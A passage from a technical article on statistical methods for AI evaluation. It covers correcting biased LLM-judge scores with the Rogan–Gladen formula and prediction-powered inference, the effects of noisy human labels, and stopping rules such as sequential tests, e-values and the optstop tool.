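Arawjo shows the same problem with 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. Trained raters had scored every essay, and their scores didn't differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Arawjo averaged the scores of six language models and compared them with the human scores on 30 essays per topic. Weighted κ, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.66. But when he ran a standard test on the models' scores, the difference between topics was highly significant (p = 0.0002). The models had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points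 on a five-point scale and underrated those on another by 0.06. With hundreds of essays, such small biases look like real differences between topics.

Higher agreement with human labels doesn't necessarily reduce false findings. In Arawjo's simulations of rating scales, tests on raw judge scores produced the most spurious findings when weighted κ was between 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason is that random errors hide a noisy judge's bias, while a more consistent judge's bias is statistically detectable. With pass/fail verdicts, a higher κ did reduce the risk, but even at a κ of 0.81, the chance of finding a difference where none existed could be 37%, instead of the intended 5%.

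### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If a and b are known, the true share of correct work, π, follows from the observed pass rate p. Since p = b + (a − b)π, subtracting b and dividing by a − b gives

π = (p − b) / (a − b)

For the earlier scorer with a = 0.90 and b = 0.05, the formula corrects a pass rate of 13.5% to (0.135 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.10, the true rate in that example. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

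Both a and b are estimates, so errors in them cause errors in the corrected rate. If a tester measured b on 60 wrong answers, of which the scorer accepted 3, the true b could easily be 0.02 or 0.08. The corrected rate would then be 13% or 7% instead of 10%. Scoring more attempts doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the labels. The formula also gives a negative corrected rate whenever the pass rate is lower than the estimated b.

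Dividing by a − b magnifies every error, more so the closer the two rates are. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the variance grows with 1/J², where J is a − b. The table assumes that half of the work is correct, the scorer has graded 1,000 attempts, and testers have measured a and b on 100 labelled items each.

| a | b | J = a − b | 95% interval for the corrected rate |
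|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 50% ± 6 points |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% ± 17 points |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 50% ± 37 points |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | no information |

If the 200 labels were a random sample of the same system's work, an evaluator could ignore the scorer and average the labels, which would give a margin of error of ± 7 points. Only the scorer in the first row gives a smaller one.

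### Prediction-powered inference

The second correction doesn't need a and b. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the judge's average on a large unlabelled set and adjust it by the judge's average error on a small labelled one. (Survey statisticians had long used the same estimator for means.) Suppose the judge averages 0.70 on 10,000 further answers from the weaker system. On the 200 labelled answers, the humans average 0.62 and the judge 0.71, so it is 0.09 too generous there. The corrected mean is

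0.70 − (0.71 − 0.62) = 0.61

The interval has two sources, because both the average error and the judge's average come from samples. With n labelled and N unlabelled answers, its half-width is

1.96 × √(variance of (judge − human)/n + variance of judge/N)

In the example, 26 wrong acceptances and 8 wrong rejections give the difference a variance of 0.162, and the judge's verdicts have a variance of 0.21. The half-width is 1.96 × √(0.162/200 + 0.21/10,000) = 0.056. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, so more human labels would reduce it, but another 10,000 verdicts would hardly help.

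This works for any judge, however biased, if the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same source and the labels played no part in building the judge. A poor judge only makes the interval wider. It can even become wider than the interval from the human labels alone, and a refinement called PPI++ prevents this (at least in large samples) by giving the judge less weight. All the methods, including Rogan–Gladen, turn out to be versions of one formula:

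estimate = human average + weight × (judge's average on the unlabelled answers − judge's average on the labelled ones)

Here the term in brackets is 0.70 − 0.71 = −0.01.

| Method | Weight | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 0.62 | ± 0.067 |
| PPI++ | 0.67 | 0.61 | ± 0.052 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 0.61 | ± 0.056 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same labels | 1/J = 1.69 | 0.60 | ± 0.083 |
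| Judge alone, uncorrected | – | 0.70 | ± 0.009 |

The uncorrected score has by far the narrowest interval, and none of the other estimates fall inside it. Rogan–Gladen does worse than using the human labels alone, so there is little reason to use it when the labels come from the system under test. Its advantage is that the labels can come from other systems, so an evaluator could measure a and b once and then correct the scores of any number of new systems without labelling their outputs, provided that the two rates stay the same.

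### How many labels a judge can save

In the example, 10,200 verdicts reduce the uncertainty from ± 0.067 to ± 0.052. To get that from human labels alone, an evaluator would need about 330 labels instead of 200, so the judge saves 40% of them. The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels:

effective number of labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

where N is now the number of all scored items, including the labelled ones. With unlimited verdicts, this approaches n/(1 − ρ²). Here ρ² is 0.40.

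Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, the effective number of labels can't exceed 2n, so the judge saves at most half of the labels however many verdicts it supplies. Their main proof covers pass/fail labels and verdicts, and a slightly weaker version covers judges that give continuous scores. The bound applies to every correction that is unbiased whatever errors the judge makes, and it assumes that the labels are a random sample of the evaluated system's results.

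A calculation shows why the limit is plausible. Suppose a system answers 90% of questions correctly, and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. The evaluator needs the judge to identify the system's few errors, but the judge makes as many errors itself. In the best case, all of the judge's mistakes are wrong rejections, so it rejects every wrong answer and an equal number of correct ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, and using the judge saves 44% of the labels. If its mistakes are evenly divided between wrong rejections and wrong acceptances, it saves 20%.

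Dorner and colleagues also tested the limit on MMLU and MT-Bench, a set of conversations. The judges saved more than half of the labels only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The limit therefore matters most for new models that may be better than any available judge. It doesn't restrict a judge with an advantage over the system, such as a reliable answer key, if that advantage makes the judge's verdicts more accurate than the system's answers.

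### What simulations of the corrections found

Simulation can test a method for computing 95% intervals, because the true value is known in a simulation. The share of intervals that contain the true value is called the coverage, and it should be 95%.

Fiedler simulated using a pass/fail judge to compare two models whose true accuracies differ by 5 points. He varied the judge's J and how much J differed between the models. PPI++ with separate labels for each model kept coverage close to 95% throughout. Rogan–Gladen with one set of labels for both models had coverage that was too low, even for moderately good judges. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, its estimates were further from the truth than the raw scores and had lower coverage. Fiedler notes that the simulated conditions suited corrections with separate labels.

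Arawjo's simulations are part of evalstats, a free Python package that applies prediction-powered inference to nine common significance tests. For each test, he created 2,046 situations with no real difference, using various combinations of judge bias and noise, and ran each situation 200 times. The corrected tests gave false positives in about 5% of runs, as intended. He then ran the whole package 717,600 times, with 15 to 1,000 items and 2 to 10 systems, and its intervals had close to 95% coverage.

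On the essays, the corrected test found no significant difference between topics (p = 0.31). Arawjo redrew the labelled sample 300 times, and the test found a difference in 15 draws (5%). A researcher using the uncorrected scores would have reached the wrong conclusion every time. These results come from the package's own developer and assume that the labelled items are a random sample. The corrected tests did worse without random sampling.

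Arawjo also warns against using the bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the data, to calculate intervals for small tests. He ran eight prompts for a small model on 120 support tickets, then drew 20-ticket tests from them. The simplest bootstrap intervals contained the true difference between two prompts in 88% of draws, and those from a more elaborate version in 82%.

His rule of thumb is to use a judge if ρ² is at least 0.4, which on average made the human labels as useful as 1.57 times as many. Below 0.2, he advises using the human labels alone. Even when ρ² is at least 0.4, a small study doesn't gain much, since 30 human labels and 300 judge scores are about as useful as 47 human labels.

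### Using error rates from one system on another

The two systems in the first table show how reusing a and b from one system can make another system's score less accurate. The judge passes 93% of the stronger system's answers, but the true share is 90%. Correcting with the weaker system's rates gives (0.93 − 0.34)/(0.94 − 0.34), or 99% with unrounded rates. The raw score was 3 points too high, and the corrected score is 9 points too high. The table's numbers are invented, but b rose even more for the verifier that Gupta and Joshi cite.

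Fiedler found a worse case when he compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where he knew the right answers. On the biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
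| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

Gemma is better at biology, but the raw scores put it clearly behind, and the shared correction more than doubles the error. PPI++ gets the direction right, though its interval lies entirely above the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J with an interval, before relying on shared rates. In biology, an evaluator would have seen from these figures that sharing rates was risky. In maths, the figures looked acceptable because the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction still produced a clear lead for Qwen that doesn't exist. Checking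 whether rates can be shared also requires labels for each model, which uses up much of the saving.

Error rates can also change with the subject. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, had people and two GPT models score customer-service calls. One of their measures penalises needless requests for confirmation. On this measure, the human average was 2.2 times GPT-4.1's for telecom calls but 0.66 times GPT-4.1's for retail calls. A correction factor from telecom would therefore more than double retail scores that are already too high. The exact ratios are uncertain because each average covers about 40 calls and the human averages use one annotator's scores. However, the ratio of the human average to GPT-5's also fell from above 1 for telecom to below 1 for retail.

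A partial remedy is to allow different rates for different kinds of output, as one version of the estimator in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does. Each kind then needs enough labels of its own.

### When the human labels are wrong

All of these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. Suppose a perfect scorer grades 1,000 attempts, 100 of which are correct, and the labellers randomly mislabel 5% of the correct attempts and 5% of the wrong ones. They accept 95 of the correct attempts and 45 of the wrong ones, or 140 in total. The scorer accepts only 95 of those 140, so it appears to reject about a third of the correct work. Its pass rate of 10% is right, but prediction-powered inference would change it to 14%.

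Taking the majority vote of several labellers reduces random errors. If three people label each attempt and their errors are independent, the error rate falls from 5% to 0.7%, and the labelled share falls to 10.6%. Voting doesn't help when all three overlook the same flaw in a long answer. The correction doesn't fix this either, because it estimates the labels these people would have given to all the work.

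Human labels can be noisy. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, cite agreement between annotators of 66% and 63% for two well-known sets of comparisons between AI answers. They also tested whether people's preferences stay the same when two answers swap places. People were inconsistent on 33% of pairs from complex tasks, and the best language models on nearly a quarter of difficult pairs. However, a judge can be consistent without being accurate.

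Noise also differs between measures within one study. Singh and colleagues' three trained annotators used the same written definitions. The range of their averages was typically 11% of the mean for the accuracy of critical details, but 77% for whether the agent reached the customer's goal despite speech-recognition errors. In one set of telecom calls, the three annotators' average counts of turns before the agent recovered from an error were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9. Correcting a judge's count with labels from the annotator with the highest average would give a result nearly four times as high as using labels from the one with the lowest.

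### Tasks on which competent people disagree

Qualified reviewers can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose 60% of them would accept a business plan and 40% would reject it. A judge that always accepts the plan agrees with a randomly chosen reviewer 60% of the time. A judge that accepts it in 60% of runs matches the reviewers' split exactly, but agrees with a random reviewer only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Testing against single labels or majority votes therefore favours the judge that always accepts, even though its results don't reflect the reviewers' disagreement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) covers such cases, and one of its measures compares the whole distribution of human ratings with the judge's.

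An average can still be meaningful if the evaluator defines it as the share of reviewers who would accept the work. Prediction-powered inference can estimate that share, as long as the evaluator picks the reviewer for each labelled item at random from the relevant group. Arawjo agrees that the method can accommodate raters who disagree, but warns that it can't create agreement among them. If people wouldn't substantially agree, he advises against combining human and LLM judges, and recommends either having people label everything or using an automated metric that is already trusted.

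The result then also depends on who the reviewers are. *EuroExec* (2026) describes a benchmark on which experts grade AI answers to executives' decision problems, and says that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Extending it to newer models gets harder once the original experts are no longer available. New experts could grade the newer models, but their scores would be comparable with the original ones only if they also regraded some of the old answers, which would show how far the two groups differ.

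## When to stop collecting results

The usual significance tests and confidence intervals assume that the evaluator decided how many results to collect without looking at them. But results arrive over hours or weeks, each one costs money, and the evaluator can watch the averages change. Statisticians call it *optional stopping* when someone uses the results so far to decide whether to collect more.

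If two systems are equally good, a single test at the 5% level will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. If an evaluator instead gives them tasks in five equal batches, tests at the 5% level after each batch, and stops at the first significant result, the error rate rises to about 14% (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969). It would be 23% if each test used separate data, but it is lower here because each later test includes the earlier results. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the error rate for other numbers of tests.

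| Tests at the 5% level | Chance of a significant result when there is no difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| unlimited | 100% |

An evaluator who repeats the statistical test after every task can easily run it hundreds of times, and one who keeps going until a difference appears is certain to find one eventually. The reported difference will also be too large on average, because the evaluator tends to stop when chance has pushed the two scores apart.

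Pocock also surveyed 40 cancer trials. In 33 of them, the investigators had analysed the results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

Statisticians have developed four kinds of remedy. All can keep the error rate at 5%, but they differ in what the evaluator has to decide before seeing any results.

| Method | What the evaluator fixes in advance | When the evaluation may stop |
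|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample size | The number of tasks and a single test | At the end |
| Group-sequential limits | The number of looks and the limit at each, or a rule for spending the permitted error | At a look where the result passes the limit |
| Wald's sequential test | Two specific hypotheses and two error rates | When the evidence reaches either limit |
| Anytime-valid methods | The null hypothesis, a rule for betting against it and a threshold | At any time, for any reason |

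### Planned samples and planned looks

To choose a fixed sample size, an evaluator decides the smallest difference worth detecting and how likely the test should be to detect it. Suppose one system solves 50% of tasks and the other 60%. If the systems get separate tasks, a 90% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level requires about 515 tasks per system. If the rates are 50% and 55%, it requires about 2,100 per system. Evaluators may be tempted to assume a large difference because it requires a smaller sample. In eight of the trials Pocock surveyed, the investigators had planned for a doubling of the median survival or disease-free time, which allowed them to use only 30 to 50 patients per treatment. He considered this a serious hindrance to cancer research.

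A group-sequential design allows several looks at the results but applies a stricter test at each. Pocock's version uses the same significance level at every look, which is 1.58% for five looks. He illustrates this with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth look, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one combination and 23 of 67 to the other. An ordinary test gives a p-value of about 4%, which would have been significant in a trial with a single test but was not under the five-look plan. Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

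O'Brien and Fleming later proposed limits that start very strict and become more lenient. *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes* describes this contrast. The last row of the next table comes from the plan of a kidney trial, *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*.

| Level required with three looks | First look | Second look | Final look | Overall error rate |
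|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5% | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| Pocock | 2.21% | 2.21% | 2.21% | 5% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.15% | 1.81% | 4.37% | 5% |

Pocock's limits make it easier to stop early than O'Brien and Fleming's, which end a trial early only if the difference is overwhelming. But with O'Brien and Fleming's limits, the final test is only slightly stricter than an ordinary one. The kidney trial needed only 14 more patients (560 instead of 546) to keep its 90% chance of detecting the planned difference.

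Both designs need a fixed number of looks. Lan and DeMets relaxed this in 1983 with *α-spending*, where α is the permitted error rate. The evaluator fixes a curve that limits how much of the 5% the tests can use by each point in data collection. If the curve is a straight line, the tests can use up to 1% by the time a fifth of the planned data is in, and up to 2.5% by the time half is in. The evaluator can then look at unplanned times, as long as the results so far didn't prompt the look.

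*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald et al., 2026) applied Pocock's approach to AI evaluation, using stored answers to 31 benchmarks from 206 models that process images and text. Stopping once the 95% interval for a model's score had shrunk to ±2.5 points would have saved 80% of the cost, and stopping when additional data barely narrowed it would have saved 44%. The paper also describes rules for stopping when two models are practically equal, when a score is clearly above or below a threshold, and when a useful difference has become unlikely.

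Arviv and colleagues' method requires the number of looks at the results to be set in advance. Its statistical guarantees therefore hold only if the user stops at a planned look, although they write that a user can stop for any reason. The guarantees also cover only one comparison at a time. Ranking 206 models involves 21,115 pairs, and for simplicity they leave out the correction that so many tests would need.

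### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald published a test in 1945 that needs no fixed number of looks. It compares two specific hypotheses, for example that a system solves 50% of tasks or that it solves 70%. After each task, the evaluator multiplies a running total, which starts at 1, by the probability of the result under the second hypothesis divided by its probability under the first. A success multiplies the total by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and a failure by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The evaluator chooses 70% if the total reaches an upper limit and 50% if it falls to a lower one:

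upper limit = (1 − β)/α, lower limit = β/(1 − α)

Here α is the permitted chance of choosing 70% when the truth is 50%, and β is the permitted chance of the opposite mistake. With α at 5% and β at 10%, the limits are 18 and 0.105.

This takes 29 tasks on average if the true rate is 70% and 23 if it is 50%, according to Wald's approximations, which are slightly too low. A fixed-sample test with the same error rates takes about 50. The sequential test's average is highest, at about 38, when the true rate is near 60% and neither hypothesis is right. According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, manufacturers used the sequential test for quality control in the Second World War, but it never became common in medical trials, possibly because a trial might never end when the true effect lies between the two hypotheses. If the results are independent, the test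 ends with probability 1, but a single run can take far longer than the average.

### A bet that can end at any time

The same multiplication works without the lower limit, and it can then be interpreted as a bet against the null hypothesis that the system solves 50% of tasks. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1. Each success multiplies it by 1.4 and each failure by 0.6. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected multiplier is 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1, so the evaluator can't expect to gain. A large stake is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis.

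Statisticians call a quantity an *e-value* if it is never negative and its expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1. A running stake that starts at 1, and that nobody can expect to grow if the null hypothesis is true, is an *e-process*. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, set out the result that makes it useful, which is Ville's inequality. If the null hypothesis is true,

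probability that the stake ever reaches c ≤ 1/c

Suppose a gambler starts a fair game with a stake of 1 and leaves if it reaches 20. Because the game is fair, the expected amount on leaving is at most 1. The gambler can therefore reach 20 in at most 1 of every 20 games on average, since reaching it more often would push the expected amount above 1. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who declares evidence when the stake reaches 20 does so falsely at most 5% of the time, however often they check the results and whatever makes them stop.

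Nine straight successes are enough, since they raise the stake to 1.4⁹, or 20.7. If the system fails one of the early tasks, it needs 11 successes in total. After 100 tasks, the stake is at least 20 if the system has solved 64, whereas a one-sided test planned for exactly 100 tasks needs only 59. The stake method needs more successes because it allows the evaluator to stop at any time. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) reports simulated studies that each tested 100 times for a difference between two groups when there was none. Uncorrected tests found a difference in 37.6% of the studies, and an e-value procedure did so in 2.2%.

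A poorly chosen bet can shrink the stake even when the null hypothesis is false. If the true rate is 55%, the stake in this example shrinks by about 4% per task in the long run, because the bet suits a rate of 70%. Multipliers of 1.1 and 0.9 would make the stake grow, though it would take around 600 tasks to reach 20. The evaluator may change the multipliers as results come in, as long as each bet is set before the result it applies to.

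To get intervals from the same idea, the evaluator bets separately against every possible success rate and keeps those for which the stake has stayed below 20. The result is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true rate. With an ordinary 95% interval, the 95% probability holds only for a sample size chosen in advance.

### Whether the stopping rule should affect the conclusion

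Suppose an agent solves 9 of 12 tasks, and the null hypothesis is that it solves half. If the evaluator planned to give it 12 tasks, the probability of a result at least this good is 7.3%. If the evaluator planned to stop at the third failure, the probability is 3.3%, because the set of possible results is different. The result is therefore significant at the 5% level only under the second plan.

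Many statisticians have found this absurd, because the tasks would have turned out the same if the evaluator had intended to follow the other plan. Under the *likelihood principle*, the data bear on a hypothesis only through the probability it gives to the results that occurred. For a success rate p, that probability is proportional to p⁹(1 − p)³ under both plans, so the plan is irrelevant. In *Sequential Medical Trials*, a review of a book by Armitage, Anscombe (1963) argued that people analysing experiments should follow this principle, and that error rates are the wrong concept for interpreting data.

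The opposing view is that a method should seldom lead to wrong conclusions. Cox (1982), in *Statistical Significance Tests*, favored measuring and controlling the probability of such conclusions, partly to guard against overinterpretation. The last row of Pocock's table is the best argument for this. If a determined evaluator is certain to reach significance, a reader learns little from a significant result without knowing how the evaluator decided to stop.

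A supporter of the likelihood principle can reply that the fault lies with significance tests. The likelihood ratio in Wald's test doesn't have this weakness, since Ville's inequality limits how often it reaches 20 by chance. Both sides can therefore use this ratio when each hypothesis specifies a single success rate. But "better than 50%" covers many success rates, and an evaluator who picks the best-fitting one after seeing the data loses the guarantee. Bayesians instead average over the possible rates using a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate was before the data, so any guarantee they can give depends on that prior.

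The two sides are partly answering different questions. One asks what can be inferred about this agent from these 12 results, and the other asks how often such an evaluation would give a misleading result. An evaluator who reports "significant at 5%" or "95% coverage" is making a claim about how often the procedure errs, so they have to account for the stopping rule, whatever they think of the likelihood principle.

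### When Bayesian conclusions survive optional stopping

Jeffrey Rouder argued in 2014 that optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians, and supported this with a simulation. In half of 40,000 experiments the true mean was zero, and in the other half he drew it from the prior. He stopped each experiment when the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or after 25 observations. The final odds were still accurate. Among experiments that ended with odds of 3.5 to 1 for a hypothesis, that hypothesis was true about 3.5 times as often as the other. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) gives a general mathematical treatment.

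de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, accept this result but point out that it depends on drawing the true values from the prior. Most researchers use a default prior, which they choose because it is convenient and wouldn't bet on. De Heide and Grünwald therefore ask whether the odds remain right for particular true values too. Under optional stopping they generally don't. The exception is a special class of priors for quantities that both hypotheses share and nobody is testing, such as the variance of the measurements. For two of the four types of default prior they distinguish, Rouder's check isn't even defined. Only a Bayesian whose prior represents their real beliefs can ignore the problem.

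For example, suppose an evaluator considers all success rates from 0% to 100% equally plausible and keeps collecting results until the 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) excludes 50%. If the true rate is exactly 50%, the interval will eventually exclude it, and the evaluator will draw the wrong conclusion. Averaged over all the rates in the prior, 95% of the intervals still contain the true rate, because this prior gives no weight to a rate of exactly 50%. That average doesn't protect an evaluator from a wrong conclusion when the true rate is 50%.

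A *Bayes factor*, the ratio of the probabilities that two hypotheses assigned to the data, does better here. If the null hypothesis is a single value, the Bayes factor against it is an e-process, so it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time when the null is true. If the null hypothesis covers many values, Polson and colleagues note that this guarantee holds only on average over the prior, and that making it hold for each value requires a special construction.

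### Optstop

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a free program from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that checks during an evaluation whether to stop collecting results. It applies two rules to repeated runs of a single item and to whole groups of items, such as one model's results on one benchmark. The precision rule stops sampling when the credible interval is narrower than a chosen width, which was 5 points for a 97% interval in the main tests. The stabilisation rule stops sampling when the interval has almost stopped narrowing.

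Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three types of score (pass/fail, graded and continuous) with three levels of performance (low, medium and high). Each setting had about 200 items with ten runs per item. All the planned trials ran, and optstop recorded when it would have stopped. Stopping early would have avoided 57% to 97% of the trials, and the scores when optstop would have stopped differed from the final scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most, on a 100-point scale.

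Ten runs of every item is a generous plan, so optstop would save less in a leaner evaluation. Pilditch also drew fixed samples of the same size as those optstop had used. Their average scores were within 1.7 points of the full result for pass/fail scores and within 0.3 points for continuous ones. A fixed sample of the right size would therefore have done about as well, but optstop has the advantage that nobody needs to know that size beforehand.

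If the statistical model is right, the precision rule guarantees a narrow interval. The evaluator can't use it to wait for a favourable result, because it depends on the interval's width and not on which system is ahead. But the interval may contain the true rate less often than stated. In a simulation, 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time, and never when it was exactly 0% or 100%.

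The simulation used fixed numbers of items, so early stopping didn't cause this shortfall. Most of it seems to arise because the interval describes the average success rate on the items tested, but the simulation compared it with the rate in the whole population of items. In the simulated data, the choice of items and the variation between runs contributed equally to the error. An interval that allows only for the variation between runs is too narrow by a factor of √2, so a nominal 94% interval would contain the population's rate 82% of the time.

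Suppose a model always gets the same half of a benchmark's 198 questions right and the other half wrong. One run per question is enough to find its exact score on those questions, but the 95% interval for its success rate on similar questions is still ±7 points.

In another check, Pilditch replayed the pass/fail and continuous results 90 times in shuffled order, and the interval at the stopping point always contained the full run's estimate. This shows that the intervals agreed with the longer run, but not that they contained the true rate.

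The stabilisation rule doesn't guarantee a narrow interval, since an interval can almost stop narrowing while it is still wide. More items would usually continue to narrow it slowly, although AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes this as the point where the data provides no more information. With the default settings, the rule wouldn't have ended any of the nine test runs.

Pilditch justifies stopping early with the Stopping Rule Principle, which follows from the likelihood principle. Under the Stopping Rule Principle, Bayesian conclusions don't depend on why sampling stopped. Pilditch concedes that it doesn't strictly apply to single items, where the prior depends on the data, but says it applies fully to groups. However, the group-level prior is a default, so de Heide and Grünwald's objection applies. The principle doesn't ensure that the intervals are right at any particular success rate.

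### Choosing questions during the evaluation

In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) construct confidence sequences for a model's average score on a fixed benchmark. Unlike optstop's intervals, theirs have guaranteed coverage whenever the evaluator stops. Hsu and Shekhar also try to narrow the interval sooner by using earlier models' results on each question to choose which one to ask next. The guarantee holds even if those results predict the new model's answers badly, though the interval then narrows more slowly.

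Choosing questions selectively requires smaller bets. To keep the estimate unbiased, the method gives more weight to questions it rarely selects, so one surprising answer to such a question could wipe out the stake. By the paper's formula, when the candidate score is 50%, the largest permitted bet is 0.67 if every question is equally likely to be selected, but 0.095 if the least likely question has a tenth of that probability. In some of the paper's experiments on synthetic data, random selection worked better than the selective methods. The paper is a preliminary version, but random selection seems a sensible default for now.

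### Repeated runs and related questions

Most of these methods assume that each result is new information. Running the same question ten times violates this assumption, as does using a benchmark with 20 questions about the same document.

Suppose a model always solves half of the questions and never solves the others, so the null hypothesis of 50% is true. The evaluator runs each question ten times and bets on every run. If the model can solve the first question, the stake reaches 20 at the ninth run. The evaluator therefore wrongly declares evidence against the null hypothesis with a probability of at least 50%, instead of at most 5%. Ville's inequality doesn't apply because, once the first run has succeeded, the next run is certain to multiply the stake by 1.4, so the bet is no longer fair.

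The evaluator can fix this by betting once per question, with the multiplier 1 + 0.8(x − 0.5), where x is the share of that question's runs that succeed. A question solved in every run then multiplies the stake by 1.4 only once. If questions share a document, the evaluator should bet once per document. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (Wang, 2026) proposes an e-process of this kind that works on blocks of related results, for a benchmark that tests whether models can read share-price charts.

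Optstop treats the runs of one item as interchangeable, and Pilditch acknowledges that this overstates the effective sample size. For example, if two runs of the same item have a correlation of 0.5, ten runs of each of 200 items carry as much information about the population of items as about 364 independent results, not 2,000.

### Rare dangerous successes

For a dangerous capability, the evaluator may want to know whether the system can ever succeed, and an average close to zero doesn't settle that. A precision rule may stop collection too early, because a long series of failures quickly narrows the interval. Optstop requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. It multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a 5-point target becomes a 1-point target.

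Pilditch tested the safeguard on simulated data with a success rate of 0.65%. optstop stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7% when the safeguard was off, and after 910 trials with an estimate of 0.8% when it was on. But the safeguard in this test was active below 10% instead of the default 1%. The early estimate of 2.7% is above that default, so the test doesn't show that the default settings would have prevented the early stop.

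If the true success rate is 0.1%, even 910 trials would produce no successes in 40% of evaluations. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a rate of 0.1% or higher takes about 3,000 failures in a row. Optstop's model can't estimate rates this low because it restricts every item's success rate to between 0.25% and 99.75%.

Evaluators would do better to base the number of trials on the highest success rate they could tolerate, and to stop earlier only if the system succeeds. A person should confirm that success, because most passes can be false positives when real successes are rare. One confirmed success shows that the system can do the task, but dividing 1 by the number of trials up to that point overstates the success rate on average.

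### When to register the rule in advance

An evaluator needs a pre-registered stopping rule when the person deciding when to stop can see the results and the claim depends on an error rate. Both conditions hold when a company watches the results of a comparison with a competitor and then reports a statistically significant lead. The dated record should name the null hypothesis, the test, the unit that counts as one result, and either the planned looks at the data and their stopping limits or the betting rule. McPherson was already asking in 1974 for trial protocols to state the number and timing of looks, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

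An ordinary statistical test remains valid if the decision to stop doesn't depend on the results, as when the budget runs out or the provider withdraws the model. Hiding the interim results from whoever makes the decision also keeps the test valid, and Pocock recommended some secrecy for clinical trials. The stated reason for stopping has to be credible, though, since someone who stopped because the result was favourable could also claim that the budget ran out. The same kind of selection occurs when an agent retries a task until the scorer passes it.

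An evaluator who has already looked at the results without a plan can write down a rule and apply it to new tasks. Choosing a bet that suits the data they have already seen doesn't correct for the unplanned look.

Exploratory work needs no such record. A developer who is comparing prompts or looking for a bug can stop whenever the answer seems clear enough, as long as nobody later presents the result as a test with a 5% error rate. The main concern is then whether another result is worth its cost. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* describes a method that weighs the expected value of each further query against its price and recommends when to stop. If the developer wants to publish the winning prompt's advantage, they can measure how much of it was luck by testing the prompts again on new tasks with a fixed plan.

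### Stopping rules and biased scorers

None of these rules corrects a biased scorer. If a system gets half of its answers right, a judge with the error rates that the earlier judge had for the weaker system (a = 0.94 and b = 0.34) passes 64% of its work. In the bet against a success rate of 50%, the stake then grows by about 3% per task and typically reaches 20 after roughly 95 tasks. Ville's inequality still holds, but only for the hypothesis that the judge passes half of the work. The evaluator would therefore reject the true claim that the system gets half of its answers right, and more data would make this error more certain.

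Comparing a shortened run with the full one can't reveal the scorer's error, because the same scorer graded both. Arviv and colleagues had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, score the stored answers, so their narrow intervals are for that model's average verdict. If a labelled sample shows that the scorer is unusable, the evaluator has to stop, however precise the scores are.

If the scorer is usable but biased, the evaluator can apply the stopping rule to the average corrected by prediction-powered inference. For the weaker system, the judge's raw average reaches a precision of ±2.5 points after about 1,300 verdicts. The corrected average would need about 1,140 human labels to reach the same precision, even with 10,000 verdicts, so the evaluator should stop collecting verdicts long before they stop collecting labels.

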